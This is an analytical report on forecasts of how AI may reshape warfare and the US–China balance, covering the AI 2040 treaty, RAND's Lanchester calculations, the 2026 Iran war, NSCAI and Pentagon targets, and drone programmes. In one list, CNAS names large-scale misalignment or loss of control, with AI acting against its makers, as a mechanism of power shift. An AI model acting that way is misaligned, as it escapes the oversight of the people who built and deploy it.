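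AI could cause a great-power war years before it produced a new weapon. The timing would depend on what leaders believed about AI. A government that expected superintelligence within a year might attack even if it was really ten years away, while one that didn't believe in superintelligence would see no reason to attack until it was too late. Estimates of when leaders will start to take superintelligence seriously may therefore matter as much as estimates of when it will arrive.

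This kind of deterrence also depends on sabotage working. The weaker side has to notice the danger in time, find the right data centres and damage them enough to delay the project by more than a few weeks. The stronger side may be better at all of this. In the slowdown ending, the United States uses its superior AI to slow China's progress by 40 per cent, so sabotage widens the gap. Missiles would be harder for the stronger side to stop than sabotage, but firing them at the United States could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

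### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow down. The paper forecasts that without a deal, AI that outperforms top human experts would lead to superintelligence in two months. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, wants this to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* treats China's agreement as plausible because China is behind in both AI and computing power in 2029, and a tie would be better than losing.

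The United States and China would move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. The group estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Alexander's essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Either state might use the untraced 1.5 per cent to train a military AI in secret, but the group calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

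A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If research speed is proportional to computing power, a step that takes two months with all the chips would take about 11 years with 1.5 per cent of them. Research may slow down less than that, because better methods can make up for missing chips and a secret project could also steal ideas or models from the inspected data centres.

The treaty would not stop AI from transforming the economy. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe output roughly doubling every year. Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. After ten years, American output would have risen ninefold relative to China's, and he thinks the United States could then easily crush China. To prevent this, both countries would confine the fastest growth to zones they monitored together.

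The danger is real, but "easily" overstates it. Nuclear weapons already protect Russia from a far richer United States. A ninefold advantage would let the United States coerce China only if the extra wealth also bought a way to stop nuclear retaliation, or if the two countries fought over something China would not risk nuclear war for. The advantage would also take a decade to build up. Pruet and colleagues note that long-run economic shifts have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

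The group proposes to deal with cheating by making the data centres easy to destroy. China would build its new ones in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other country's forces could easily reach them. If the treaty collapsed, China would destroy its computers before the Americans could seize them, and the United States would do the same in Mongolia. Larsen recognises the risk that the data centres would survive. Both countries would then start racing again with far more computing power than they had when they signed the treaty, and the takeoff could be even faster than the one they had tried to avoid.

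## How fast do defence researchers expect AI to change warfare?

Defence researchers who give dates mostly expect AI to take at least a decade to transform warfare, much longer than it takes in the scenarios of superhuman AI. Many of the main studies describe the direction or order of the changes but give no dates.

The latest date comes from Paul Scharre, vice-president of the Washington think tank CNAS, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he said a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control, was several decades away. CSET's essay on revolutions in military affairs, from 2024 or earlier, predicted only gradual change over the next decade or so. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) is at the fast end and expects AI to exceed human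 cognitive ability within a decade and to disrupt war immediately and totally.

Three larger studies from 2026 give no date for when AI will transform warfare. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues at RAND, was published in January. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* followed in August, and CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, by Andrew Lohn, in September.

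| Study | Made in | What it expects | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, essay on RMAs | 2024 or earlier | Gradual change, no revolution | The next decade or so |
| Scharre, interview with Rodriguez | October 2025 | Combat too fast for people to control | Several decades |
| Heitzenrater and colleagues | January 2026 | Gains for mass, deception and cyber defence | No date |
| Zweibelson | February 2026 | Immediate and total disruption | Within a decade |
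| CNAS | August 2026 | Four phases of competition over AGI | A sequence without dates |
| CSET, Lohn's report | September 2026 | A few decisive advantages, many smaller ones | No date |

### Can cheap aircraft beat better ones?

Heitzenrater and colleagues at RAND ask how four basic contests in warfare would change if AI removed human intelligence as a constraint, so that armed forces no longer ran short of good pilots, analysts and planners. They assume this has already happened, so they don't address when it might. Their findings describe where warfare might end up, and some could come true long before others, since a one-way attack drone needs far less intelligence than a system that plans deception across an ocean.

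The RAND team thinks AI favours quantity over quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains their reasoning that an aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or training flights, and that an air force can store it for years like a missile. China's crewed J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would.

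RAND's example sets 300 excellent aircraft against 950 cheaper ones. In a fight between equal numbers, the excellent aircraft would at first destroy nine opponents for each one they lost. The example uses a model of attrition that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the time of the First World War. Each aircraft destroys enemies at a steady rate, so a side's losses at any moment depend on how many enemies are still flying. If x is the number of excellent aircraft, y the number of cheap ones and k the rate at which one cheap aircraft destroys excellent ones, then:

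rate at which x falls = k × y

rate at which y falls = 9k × x

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that 9x² − y² stays constant throughout the battle. The excellent force wins if that number is positive, and the cheap force wins if it is negative. This is Lanchester's square law, in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

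- The 300 excellent aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000.
- The 950 cheap aircraft have a strength of 950² = 902,500.

The cheap force wins with about 304 aircraft left, the square root of the difference. It has lost 646 aircraft to destroy 300.

The cheaper force wins only narrowly, although ScienceBlog's article has it winning "every time". It would lose if it had fewer than 900 aircraft, or if each excellent aircraft were worth slightly more than ten opponents. The RAND team thinks nine to one is about the largest advantage anyone can get over a sophisticated enemy, because Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* discusses an earlier RAND analysis that gave China's opponents an advantage of 27 to 1. Under the square law, China would have needed about 5.2 times as many aircraft as its opponents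 to overcome that advantage.

The cost argument has more room for error. At RAND's price ratio, 950 robotic fighters cost as much as about 202 J-20s, so the price of 300 J-20s would buy 1,410 robots. Each J-20 would have to be worth 22 robots (4.7²) for the two forces to be evenly matched.

However, the square law assumes that every aircraft on both sides can fight at once and that each survivor immediately finds a new target. If the 950 cheap aircraft arrived in three equal waves, the excellent force would defeat each wave in turn and still have about 238 of its 300 aircraft left. If the battle broke up into separate duels, each side's strength would be proportional to its numbers rather than their square, and the excellent force would win easily, with a strength of 2,700 to 950.

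The side using cheap aircraft therefore needs software that lets them act together. Scharre told Rodriguez that 10,000 drones finding targets independently are very different from 10,000 drones cooperating, and that the drones in Ukraine mostly don't cooperate. He expects a shift to cooperating swarms over the next several decades. If RAND's result depends on such swarms, Scharre's forecast is a better guide to when it will hold than when cheap drones first appeared.

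The law also leaves out range, fuel, ammunition, reinforcements and retreat. It explains the Me 262's defeat by numbers, but American pilots often attacked the jets during takeoff or landing, when the jets' speed was no help.

### Hiding, command and hacking

The RAND team expects AI to help forces hide at least as much as it helps them find each other. An AI system could direct thousands of decoys, move troops when no satellite is overhead, generate fake radio traffic and deliberately reveal some real units to add to the confusion. An earlier War on the Rocks article on such "fog of war machines" suggested planting signs of fakery in genuine radio traffic so that an enemy would dismiss it.

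RAND argues that hiders benefit because combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard. This means that no known method is always quick when the problem is large. But delivery companies plan good routes every day even though finding the shortest one is also NP-hard, and finding most of the real missile launchers may likewise be enough to win a conventional battle. RAND argues more convincingly that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have. The same limit applies to an AI searching for submarines, as in the thought experiment by Pruet and colleagues.

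Heitzenrater and the rest of the RAND team expect less change in command. They expect armed forces to keep "mission command", in which senior officers set the objective and local units choose how to reach it, rather than let a single headquarters direct everything or each machine decide for itself. AI makes both levels more capable, but headquarters and the unit at the front each still know things the other doesn't.

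Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, agrees that mission command can survive but expects a larger change inside it. Traditionally, staff collect, compare and interpret reports by hand, one step after another. AI takes over much of this work, so the thinking moves to a network of people and machines rather than simply getting faster. Scharre goes further and expects swarms to require more decentralised structures. He argues that armies have squads, companies and battalions mainly because one person can't give orders to 10,000 soldiers. If he is right, the adoption lag will be longer than RAND's finding implies, because armies will have to redraw their chains of command as well as learn new software.

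In cyberwarfare, attackers now have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders must protect everything. The RAND team thinks AI could reduce that advantage by helping programmers remove flaws from software before anyone uses it. The AI that guards a network would also become a target, since an attacker who controlled it could reach everything it protects.

AI may help attackers first and defenders later, because armed forces keep weapons and their software for decades, and attackers can use AI against old code long before it is replaced. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that the best cyber capabilities of that time would be openly available in 12 to 18 months, between April and October 2027. His estimate does not cover who would win a cyberwar fought with them.

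RAND concludes that the United States should look for ways to use AI in mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Competing on quantity may suit China better than the United States, because Chinese industry dominates the market for small commercial drones. The US Army was buying only 50,000 drones when Ukraine was making four million a year.

### Would the first state with AGI win?

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* takes the arrival of AGI as given and asks how it could change the distribution of power between the United States and China. It proposes five mechanisms:

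- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI acts against its makers' intentions
- political effects that follow from the other changes

Only one of these is directly military, and loss of control could weaken the country that built the AGI. CNAS doesn't expect AGI to bring dominance automatically. The AGI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not bring dominance at all.

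The report then follows the competition through four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. The length of the third phase matters most for the military balance, but CNAS does not estimate it. The AI Futures Project found in mid-2026 that the American lead in models was seven months. If that lead held, the United States would be alone in having AGI for seven months. That might be long enough for a cyberattack, but in the earlier illustrative example, a state with AI's help still needed four years to field new weapons.

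The phases may also be hard to tell apart, because AGI might emerge gradually or in secret. CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first. If China made similar preparations, the third phase would probably be short, and the second more dangerous.

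Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives another reason to doubt an easy victory. War is so competitive that enemies adapt, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve. The paper predicts that AGI will bring real military advantages, but that being first will help less than people usually suppose.

In his CSET report, Lohn writes that to win through better AI, a state has to develop it, deploy it, gain some specific advantage from it and then turn that advantage into victory despite the enemy's efforts. He examines eight kinds of advantage, with examples from chess, sport, finance and cybersecurity, and finds that superior AI can be decisive, substantial, negligible or counterproductive. He expects some decisive advantages, but thinks that bottlenecks unrelated to AI, countermeasures, and leads that are too small or too brief will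 limit their number.

For the final step, Lohn describes six theories of victory, including cooperation, in which both sides gain; dominance, in which the stronger side imposes its will; and denial, which stops an adversary from achieving its goals. NSI's *U.S. Military Theories of Victory for a War with the People's Republic of China* (2024) summarises a briefing by Jacob Heim (one of the seven RAND authors) and others, who define a theory of victory as a causal explanation of why one's side will win. They list five for a war with China: dominance, denial, devaluing, brinkmanship and cost-imposition.

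The forecast date depends on whether the forecaster is asking when AI will allow denial or when it will allow dominance, because denial requires much less from AI. A defender who can sink enough of an invasion fleet wins that war, even if the attacker keeps its cities, factories and nuclear missiles. A forecaster who equates "winning the AI race" with dominance may therefore date the shift too late.

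### Why Scharre expects it to take decades

CSET's older essay tested AI against the four elements of a revolution in military affairs and found that it did not yet qualify. The technology was advancing fast but failed in unfamiliar conditions. Armed forces had many AI projects, but prominent ones, such as uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters, were at an early stage. AI had done little to change how forces planned to fight, and neither the United States nor China had reorganised its forces because of it.

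That test's findings about the technology are now dated, because models have improved enormously. Its findings about operations and organisation have held up better. The Pentagon has since put large language models on both its classified and unclassified networks, where three million people can use them and more than a million have, but using them to draft and search documents does not amount to a new way of fighting.

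Scharre's forecast rests mainly on that organisational problem. Warships have had automated defences since at least the 1980s, because people can't react in time to several incoming missiles. He expects machine control to spread from this small area until thousands of drones on each side respond to each other along a whole front, with commanders watching like coaches from the sidelines. Competition pushes armed forces to automate, because a faster enemy leaves little time for human approval, but they hold back because nobody knows what works until there is a war. He expects the change to come fastest in cyberwarfare, where supplies and vehicles don't slow AI down.

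Scharre gave no probabilities, and his forecast of "several decades" can't be proven wrong before the 2040s. He also made it before the advances of 2026. But faster progress in models would not by itself persuade a navy to replace piloted aircraft with drones. *Losing the War of the Future* (Scharre, 2026), his June 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, describes how the US Navy reduced its planned carrier-based combat drone to a tanker that refuels crewed fighters. The combat drone could have greatly extended the carrier's reach, but every drone on deck takes the place of a piloted aircraft.

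Pressure can also shorten these delays. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan waited years for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs. After Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them a priority in 2007, the military fielded 10,000 in about eighteen months. But those vehicles protected soldiers doing a familiar job and did not replace anyone, so the case is weak evidence of how fast an air force would accept drones in place of pilots.

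The essay is much more urgent than the interview, but the two are consistent because Scharre thinks both that fully machine-speed combat is far away and that the United States is losing its technological edge now. Chinese companies stay close behind partly by training their models on the output of American ones. He thinks withholding the best models from public release and stopping this copying could extend a three-month lead to 18 months. By the second calculation above, the extra 15 months help only if the United States does not lose them through slower adoption.

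Scharre argues that methods matter more than equipment, citing Stephen Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, in which the average technological gap between opponents was less than three years. This average indicates that large gaps were uncommon in those wars. It does not show that a large gap would be harmless, and it suggests that historians have few recent examples of the 20-year lead described in some AI scenarios.

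### What the 2026 war with Iran showed

The United States fought Iran from 28 February to 8 April 2026. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, and Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Scharre thinks the war was probably the first in which large language models played a significant part on the battlefield. The models were built into Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources. The American military used AI to rank targets and to plan which aircraft and weapons to use against them, while commanders often redirected aircraft already in flight.

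This happened just over three years after ChatGPT made such models widely known. But the models fitted into existing headquarters, and American aircraft would almost certainly have dominated Iran's skies even without them.

Iran's drones had a clearer effect, mostly because they were cheap. A Shahed attack drone costs about $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates, and a Patriot interceptor costs $4 million. A defender who uses one Patriot per drone spends at least 114 times as much as the attacker. Cheaper interceptors would change that ratio. The American Merops costs around $15,000, which is less than half the higher estimate for a Shahed and about twice the lower one.

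Iranian attacks on bases destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and killed seven service members. Missiles, not drones, destroyed a $300 million E-3 radar aircraft, leaving only 15 in the fleet, and hit five refuelling tankers. These losses show how much Lanchester's equations omit, since a better aircraft is no harder to destroy when it is parked on a runway.

When Scharre's essay appeared in June, the Iranian government was still in power and had a hold on the Strait of Hormuz. The United States had won nearly every contest in the air without achieving its aims, an example of what Lohn describes as a military advantage that does not lead to victory.

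The war may also have affected the balance between the United States and China. The United States used about half its Patriot interceptors and 50 to 80 per cent of those for THAAD, its system for stopping ballistic missiles at high altitude. Replacing them will take years, and American bases in Asia will be less well protected until then. If the American position there looks worse in 2027 or 2028, the shortage of interceptors will be part of the reason, whatever effect AI has had by then.

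## What have governments and official commissions forecast?

Most of the dates governments have published for military AI are targets or warnings rather than forecasts. The main American forecasts are for a large change in warfare by about 2035, but they don't cover whether the United States or China would gain from it. The Pentagon missed its targets of an "AI-ready" military by 2025 and thousands of cheap autonomous drones by August 2025.

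A warning is harder to score than a target because it usually describes what will happen if the government fails to act. If the government acts and the bad outcome doesn't happen, those who gave the warning can say it worked, while their critics can say the danger was never real.

### An AI-ready military by 2025

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, contains two targets and two warnings. Schmidt also made his own rough forecast.

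| Statement in 2021 | Kind | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon should have the foundations for using AI widely | Target | 2025 | Missed |
| The armed forces should be AI-ready | Target | 2025 | Missed overall, though some units were using AI heavily |
| The US military could lose its technical advantage unless it adopts AI faster | Warning | About 2031 | Not yet due |
| China could become the world leader in AI if trends do not change | Warning | About 2031 | Not yet due |
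| China is a few years from surpassing American technical capabilities (Schmidt) | Forecast | Mid-2020s | Had not happened in leading AI models by mid-2026 |

NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines an AI-ready department as one whose personnel have basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. This is a low standard compared with a shift in the military balance, since a force could meet it and still fight much as before. Schmidt and Work judged in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that the government was "a long way" from being AI-ready. The commission could only recommend the deadline.

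The best evidence that the Pentagon missed it comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The commission had called the shortage of talent the greatest obstacle to readiness. In its December report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. All three of GAO's recommendations were still open in September 2025. The Pentagon expected to finish identifying these workers by the end of March 2027, fifteen months after the end of 2025, the latest date that "by 2025" could mean.

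GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), another report with the same main title, found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI and no timetable for writing it. In May 2025, officials were still reviewing a draft of part of that guidance.

Few people had the software by the deadline either. Fortune (2026) reports that 80,000 Pentagon personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025, or about 2 per cent of its 3.5 million staff. By June 2026 the number was 1.5 million, or 43 per cent. The Pentagon therefore missed the target but made up much of the shortfall in access within six months. These figures count users and do not measure whether the tools improved anyone's work.

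Some headquarters were far ahead of the average. US Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks. The war began two months after the deadline, when the American military still could not say how many AI specialists it employed.

The warnings are harder to assess because the commission worded them in different ways. The executive summary says the armed forces "could" lose their technical advantage within a decade, which would be true even if the chance were small. A passage quoted by Marine Corps Times (2021) says the United States will "likely" lose its leadership in AI unless it acts, which implies a probability above one half. Losing the lead in AI is also a different event from losing a military advantage.

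Schmidt's forecast had the shortest timeline. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* reports that he and other commission leaders thought China was only a few years from surpassing the United States in technical capabilities. Five years later, the AI Futures Project still put the best American models about seven months ahead of China's. But "technical capabilities" could cover much more than the best models, so the forecast is too vague to call simply wrong.

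### The Army War College's forecast for 2035

*Techno Warfare 2035* (Carlson, Arvelo and colleagues, 2023) forecasts, with probabilities, what "intelligentized warfare" will look like in 2035. This is the Chinese military's term for warfare in which AI is central to command, sensing and weapons. Five officers studying at the US Army War College produced the study at the request of the Army's training command, after eight months of interviews and reading. They also used the nominal group technique, in which people write down ideas separately before discussing and ranking them together. The study was coursework for a master's degree and does not represent the Army's official view.

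Each phrase in the study stands for a range of probabilities:

| Forecast | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms bring about a revolution in military affairs by 2035 | Almost certain | 86–99% |
| States with advanced technology use partly automated "techno-sentient" warfare by 2035 | Highly likely | 71–85% |
| Gene editing and other technology transform small special-operations units by 2035 | Highly likely | 71–85% |
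| States that fight in this new way face wars of attrition | Almost certain | 86–99% |
| Wars of annihilation increase when such a state fights a conventional opponent | Likely | 56–70% |
| AGI does not arrive until 2040 at the earliest | About even | 46–55% |

The two forecasts about kinds of war bear most directly on the military balance. Carlson and her co-authors expect new technology to bring quick victories over old-fashioned armies, as in the Gulf War and Azerbaijan's 44-day defeat of Armenia in 2020. But they expect two modern forces to adapt to each other and wear each other down. If they are right, AI could transform a war between the United States and China by 2035 without giving either side a decisive advantage.

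They expect AGI or superintelligence to bring a larger change, and their odds imply a roughly even chance of AGI before 2040. They finished in May 2023, and their timeline now looks late compared with the Metaculus median for AGI, which was February 2033 by September 2026.

The study gives precise percentages for loosely defined events. It uses a definition from RAND under which a revolution in military affairs need only make one of a leading power's core skills obsolete or create a new core skill. By that test, someone could argue that Ukraine's drones had already caused a revolution. Krepinevich's four-part test would be harder to pass.

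The gene-editing forecast looks much too confident. A soldier aged 20 in 2035 was born in 2015, three years before the first known birth of gene-edited children. Scientists would therefore have to edit the genes of adults, show that this made them better soldiers and win approval to use it within twelve years of the study. The officers rated their overall confidence, a measure of the quality of their evidence, as only "moderate", which is a weak basis for probabilities as high as 99 per cent.

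### British and NATO studies look further ahead

Britain and NATO publish studies with longer horizons. The British Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (seventh edition, 2024) looks ahead to 2055. NATO's *Science & Technology Trends* (2025) looks ahead to 2045 and treats a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology as one of its main trends.

These end dates show how far ahead planners want to look, not when anyone expects AI to change the balance. The studies mainly describe trends and possibilities, so events will rarely prove them wrong.

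### Congress orders a study of AGI

An official American assessment of AGI is due on 31 January 2027. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, required the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead it, and most of its other members are senior officials and the second-ranking officers of the armed services.

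The law gives the committee several jobs that bear on forecasting:

- analyse the forecast path of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons
- assess how adversaries' technology, operations and doctrine may develop, including any pursuit of AGI
- analyse how advanced AI would affect American operations, training and resources
- develop ways to defend against an adversary's advanced AI

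Together these cover most of what a forecaster needs to estimate fielding dates for both sides. The committee must also write a policy for adopting AI more advanced than any that exists, including ways for people to override that AI. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report but can put the rest in a classified annex.

The law doesn't require a date or a probability, and it doesn't define AGI. The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". Congress left that definition out of the final law, so the committee can choose a looser or stricter one, and that choice alone could move its forecast by years.

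It isn't clear whether the committee has met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign as of 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or held a meeting, and none seems to have appeared since. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either step. But the committee has no budget or staff of its own and has to meet only once every three months. Even if the Pentagon set it up on time, the committee might meet only three or four times before its report was due.

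Some members of Congress want more than the minimum. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks sent a letter asking for a briefing within 60 days and suggesting questions for the committee. One was whether AI that speeds up AI research could give one country an enduring lead (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). An answer would be more useful for judging the military balance than a date for AGI alone. The committee will exist until the end of 2027, so it could revise its first answers as AI improves.

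### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), issued an AI strategy memorandum. He wrote that AI "will re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade", or by early 2036 (Department of War, 2026). He gave no probability and did not say what would count as redefining military affairs.

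Most of the document consists of orders. It starts seven projects:

- Swarm Forge tests new ways to fight with and against AI.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for planning campaigns and directing attacks.
- Ender's Foundry builds better simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant works on deterrence.
- GenAI.mil gives three million staff access to leading AI models.
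- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

| What the memorandum requires | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Commands and services share data catalogues, choose three further AI projects each and appoint leaders for AI integration | 8 February 2026 |
| Components submit plans for hiring and training AI specialists | 10 March 2026 |
| The Pentagon's AI office sets tests of whether models answer objectively | 9 April 2026 |
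| Officials add permission for "any lawful use" to AI contracts | 8 July 2026 |
| All seven projects give a first demonstration to users | 9 July 2026 |
| The military has the newest AI models | Within 30 days of each public release |

All the fixed dates have passed, but most were for internal steps that outsiders cannot check. The 30-day rule matters most for the adoption lag. If the Pentagon follows it and the United States keeps its seven-month lead in models, American forces could have each new model about six months before China has an equivalent. That would be a real advantage in finding software flaws, but a much smaller one in fielding new drones.

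The memorandum directs commanders to redesign their procedures as if current AI had existed when those procedures were first written, because updating software is not enough. That work is at an earlier stage. An Army announcement from October 2026, reproduced in Soldier Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy Demonstrates Hazard Avoidance and Adaptive Mission Execution* (2026), describes plans to test an autonomous artillery battery and several autonomous companies. These units are experimental, and the Army has not yet decided how the rest of the force should change.

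Under the strategy, officials are to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Less testing could put AI into service sooner, but commanders may then take longer to trust it, or stop using it after a serious failure.

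The nineteenfold rise in users came in the winter and spring after the Pentagon moved its main AI office into its research branch in 2025. It counts against critics' prediction of slower adoption, at least for office software. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* had argued that the move would lead the military to think AI wasn't ready for regular use.

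In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the same office the Super Intelligence Office. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, so an official date for fielding it may not refer to AI that surpasses the best humans.

### Drone targets and deliveries

Forecasts about drones are easier to check because drones can be counted. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China. At the deadline it had delivered hundreds, according to officials who spoke to DefenseScoop (2025). That is less than half the target, even if "multiple thousands" meant only 2,000.

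Officials still described Replicator-1 as a success. Responsible Statecraft contrasts their statements with the Congressional Research Service's finding that only hundreds of systems had arrived. T.S. Allen, a former director of the project, also said it had delivered hundreds, but he declared "mission accomplished" in an interview (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified.

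The Pentagon then set a much larger target with its $1.1 billion Drone Dominance programme, which buys small attack drones in four rounds, each after a competition. When Hegseth announced the programme in December 2025, the plan was to acquire 340,000 drones by 2028, according to Trimble's *Drone Dominance Program Seeks 340,000 Drones By 2028*. UNITED24 Media instead gives totals of more than 200,000 by 2027 and more than 300,000 by early 2028, while written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) gives more than 200,000 by January 2028.

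These figures may describe the same plan with different cut-off dates. The last round is for 150,000 drones, so whether it is counted would explain most of the difference. The testimony is also about buying drones, while the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, from June 2026, sets a goal of fielding more than 200,000 by 2027. A drone can count as bought once the order is signed, but soldiers cannot use it until the company has built and delivered it.

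Early drone deliveries fell behind schedule. In March 2026 an official promised that units would receive the first 30,000 drones over the next five months (DefenseScoop, 2026). By mid-June the Pentagon had accepted a first batch, and companies had shipped nearly 2,000 more. In August a shortage of components was slowing deliveries (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). In September the Pentagon chose the winners of the second round and planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

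The first two rounds therefore cover about 90,000 drones. Reaching 200,000 would take another 110,000, and reaching 340,000 another 250,000. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* gives a target price of $2,300 per drone for the final round, but by June 2026 the Pentagon was aiming for about $3,000. For 150,000 drones, that adds about $105 million, nearly a tenth of the programme's budget.

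Even if the United States succeeds in buying 340,000 drones over two years, that is 170,000 a year, about 4 per cent of the four million a year that Ukraine was making.

### How incentives affect official dates

Officials and commissioners often publish forecasts to win funding. The NSCAI wanted the government to raise non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. VentureBeat noted that the commission's members included senior figures from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. These companies could profit from a larger government market for AI. The NSCAI's warning could still be correct, but someone asking for money has a reason to predict a danger "within the next decade", which is close enough to need action in the next budget and far enough away to prevent.

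Officials who want money from Congress have a reason to say the United States is falling behind. Deterrence can encourage the opposite exaggeration, because saying that US forces are ready may discourage a Chinese attack. Replicator's leaders were speaking to both Congress and China. If they had announced that the programme had fallen far short, they would also have told China that the drones meant to deter it were missing.

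Secrecy can hide success as well as failure. The United States put the F-117 stealth aircraft into service in 1983 but did not publicly acknowledge it until 1988. The public record of military AI could be missing something equally important. It is more reliable on large programmes, which are hard to hide, than on cyberweapons.

The most reliable evidence comes from auditors, delivery records and officials who admit something that hurts their own case, as Allen did in confirming that Replicator had delivered only hundreds of systems. This evidence suggests that the Pentagon adopts AI at different speeds for different kinds of work. It gave commercial AI tools to more than 1.4 million additional people in six months, but its effort to identify its AI workforce will last at least six years from the commission's 2021 report, even if it meets its current schedule. Forecasters can use these durations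 to estimate how long the Pentagon will take to adopt more advanced AI. Officials' promises of change within a decade are much less useful because the officials do not specify which war would turn out differently.

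## When could China match or overtake the United States in military AI?

China could match the United States in some parts of military AI years before others, and it probably already leads in mass-producing drones and robots. Most estimates from 2026 put its best AI models four to nine months behind the best American ones. American companies control about seven times as much AI computing power. The United States probably also leads in military data and in fitting AI into its forces, though outsiders can barely measure either.

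Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief for part of the Biden administration, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that neither country is likely to win outright. An edge in one area does not automatically carry over to others. The United States might keep the best models while China is better at putting slightly weaker, cheaper AI into factories and machines. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an earlier essay by Kahl and Mitre, counts five separate races, including one to integrate AI into national security organisations.

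If Kahl is right, there is no single date when China overtakes the United States, and the layer that matters most depends on the kind of war. Having the best model matters a great deal in a surprise cyberattack, while factories matter more in a long war of attrition.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which it uses to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so Qwen3-Max was about five months behind. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

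The result for any one model is very uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, so the model could have been anywhere from weaker than an Anthropic model released seven months earlier to better than GPT-5, the best American model at the time. The seven-month average is more reliable because it draws on several years of releases.

China's lag may have shortened in 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. This gap is only a rough guide to China's position, since some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are not Chinese. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project still estimated China's lag at seven months.

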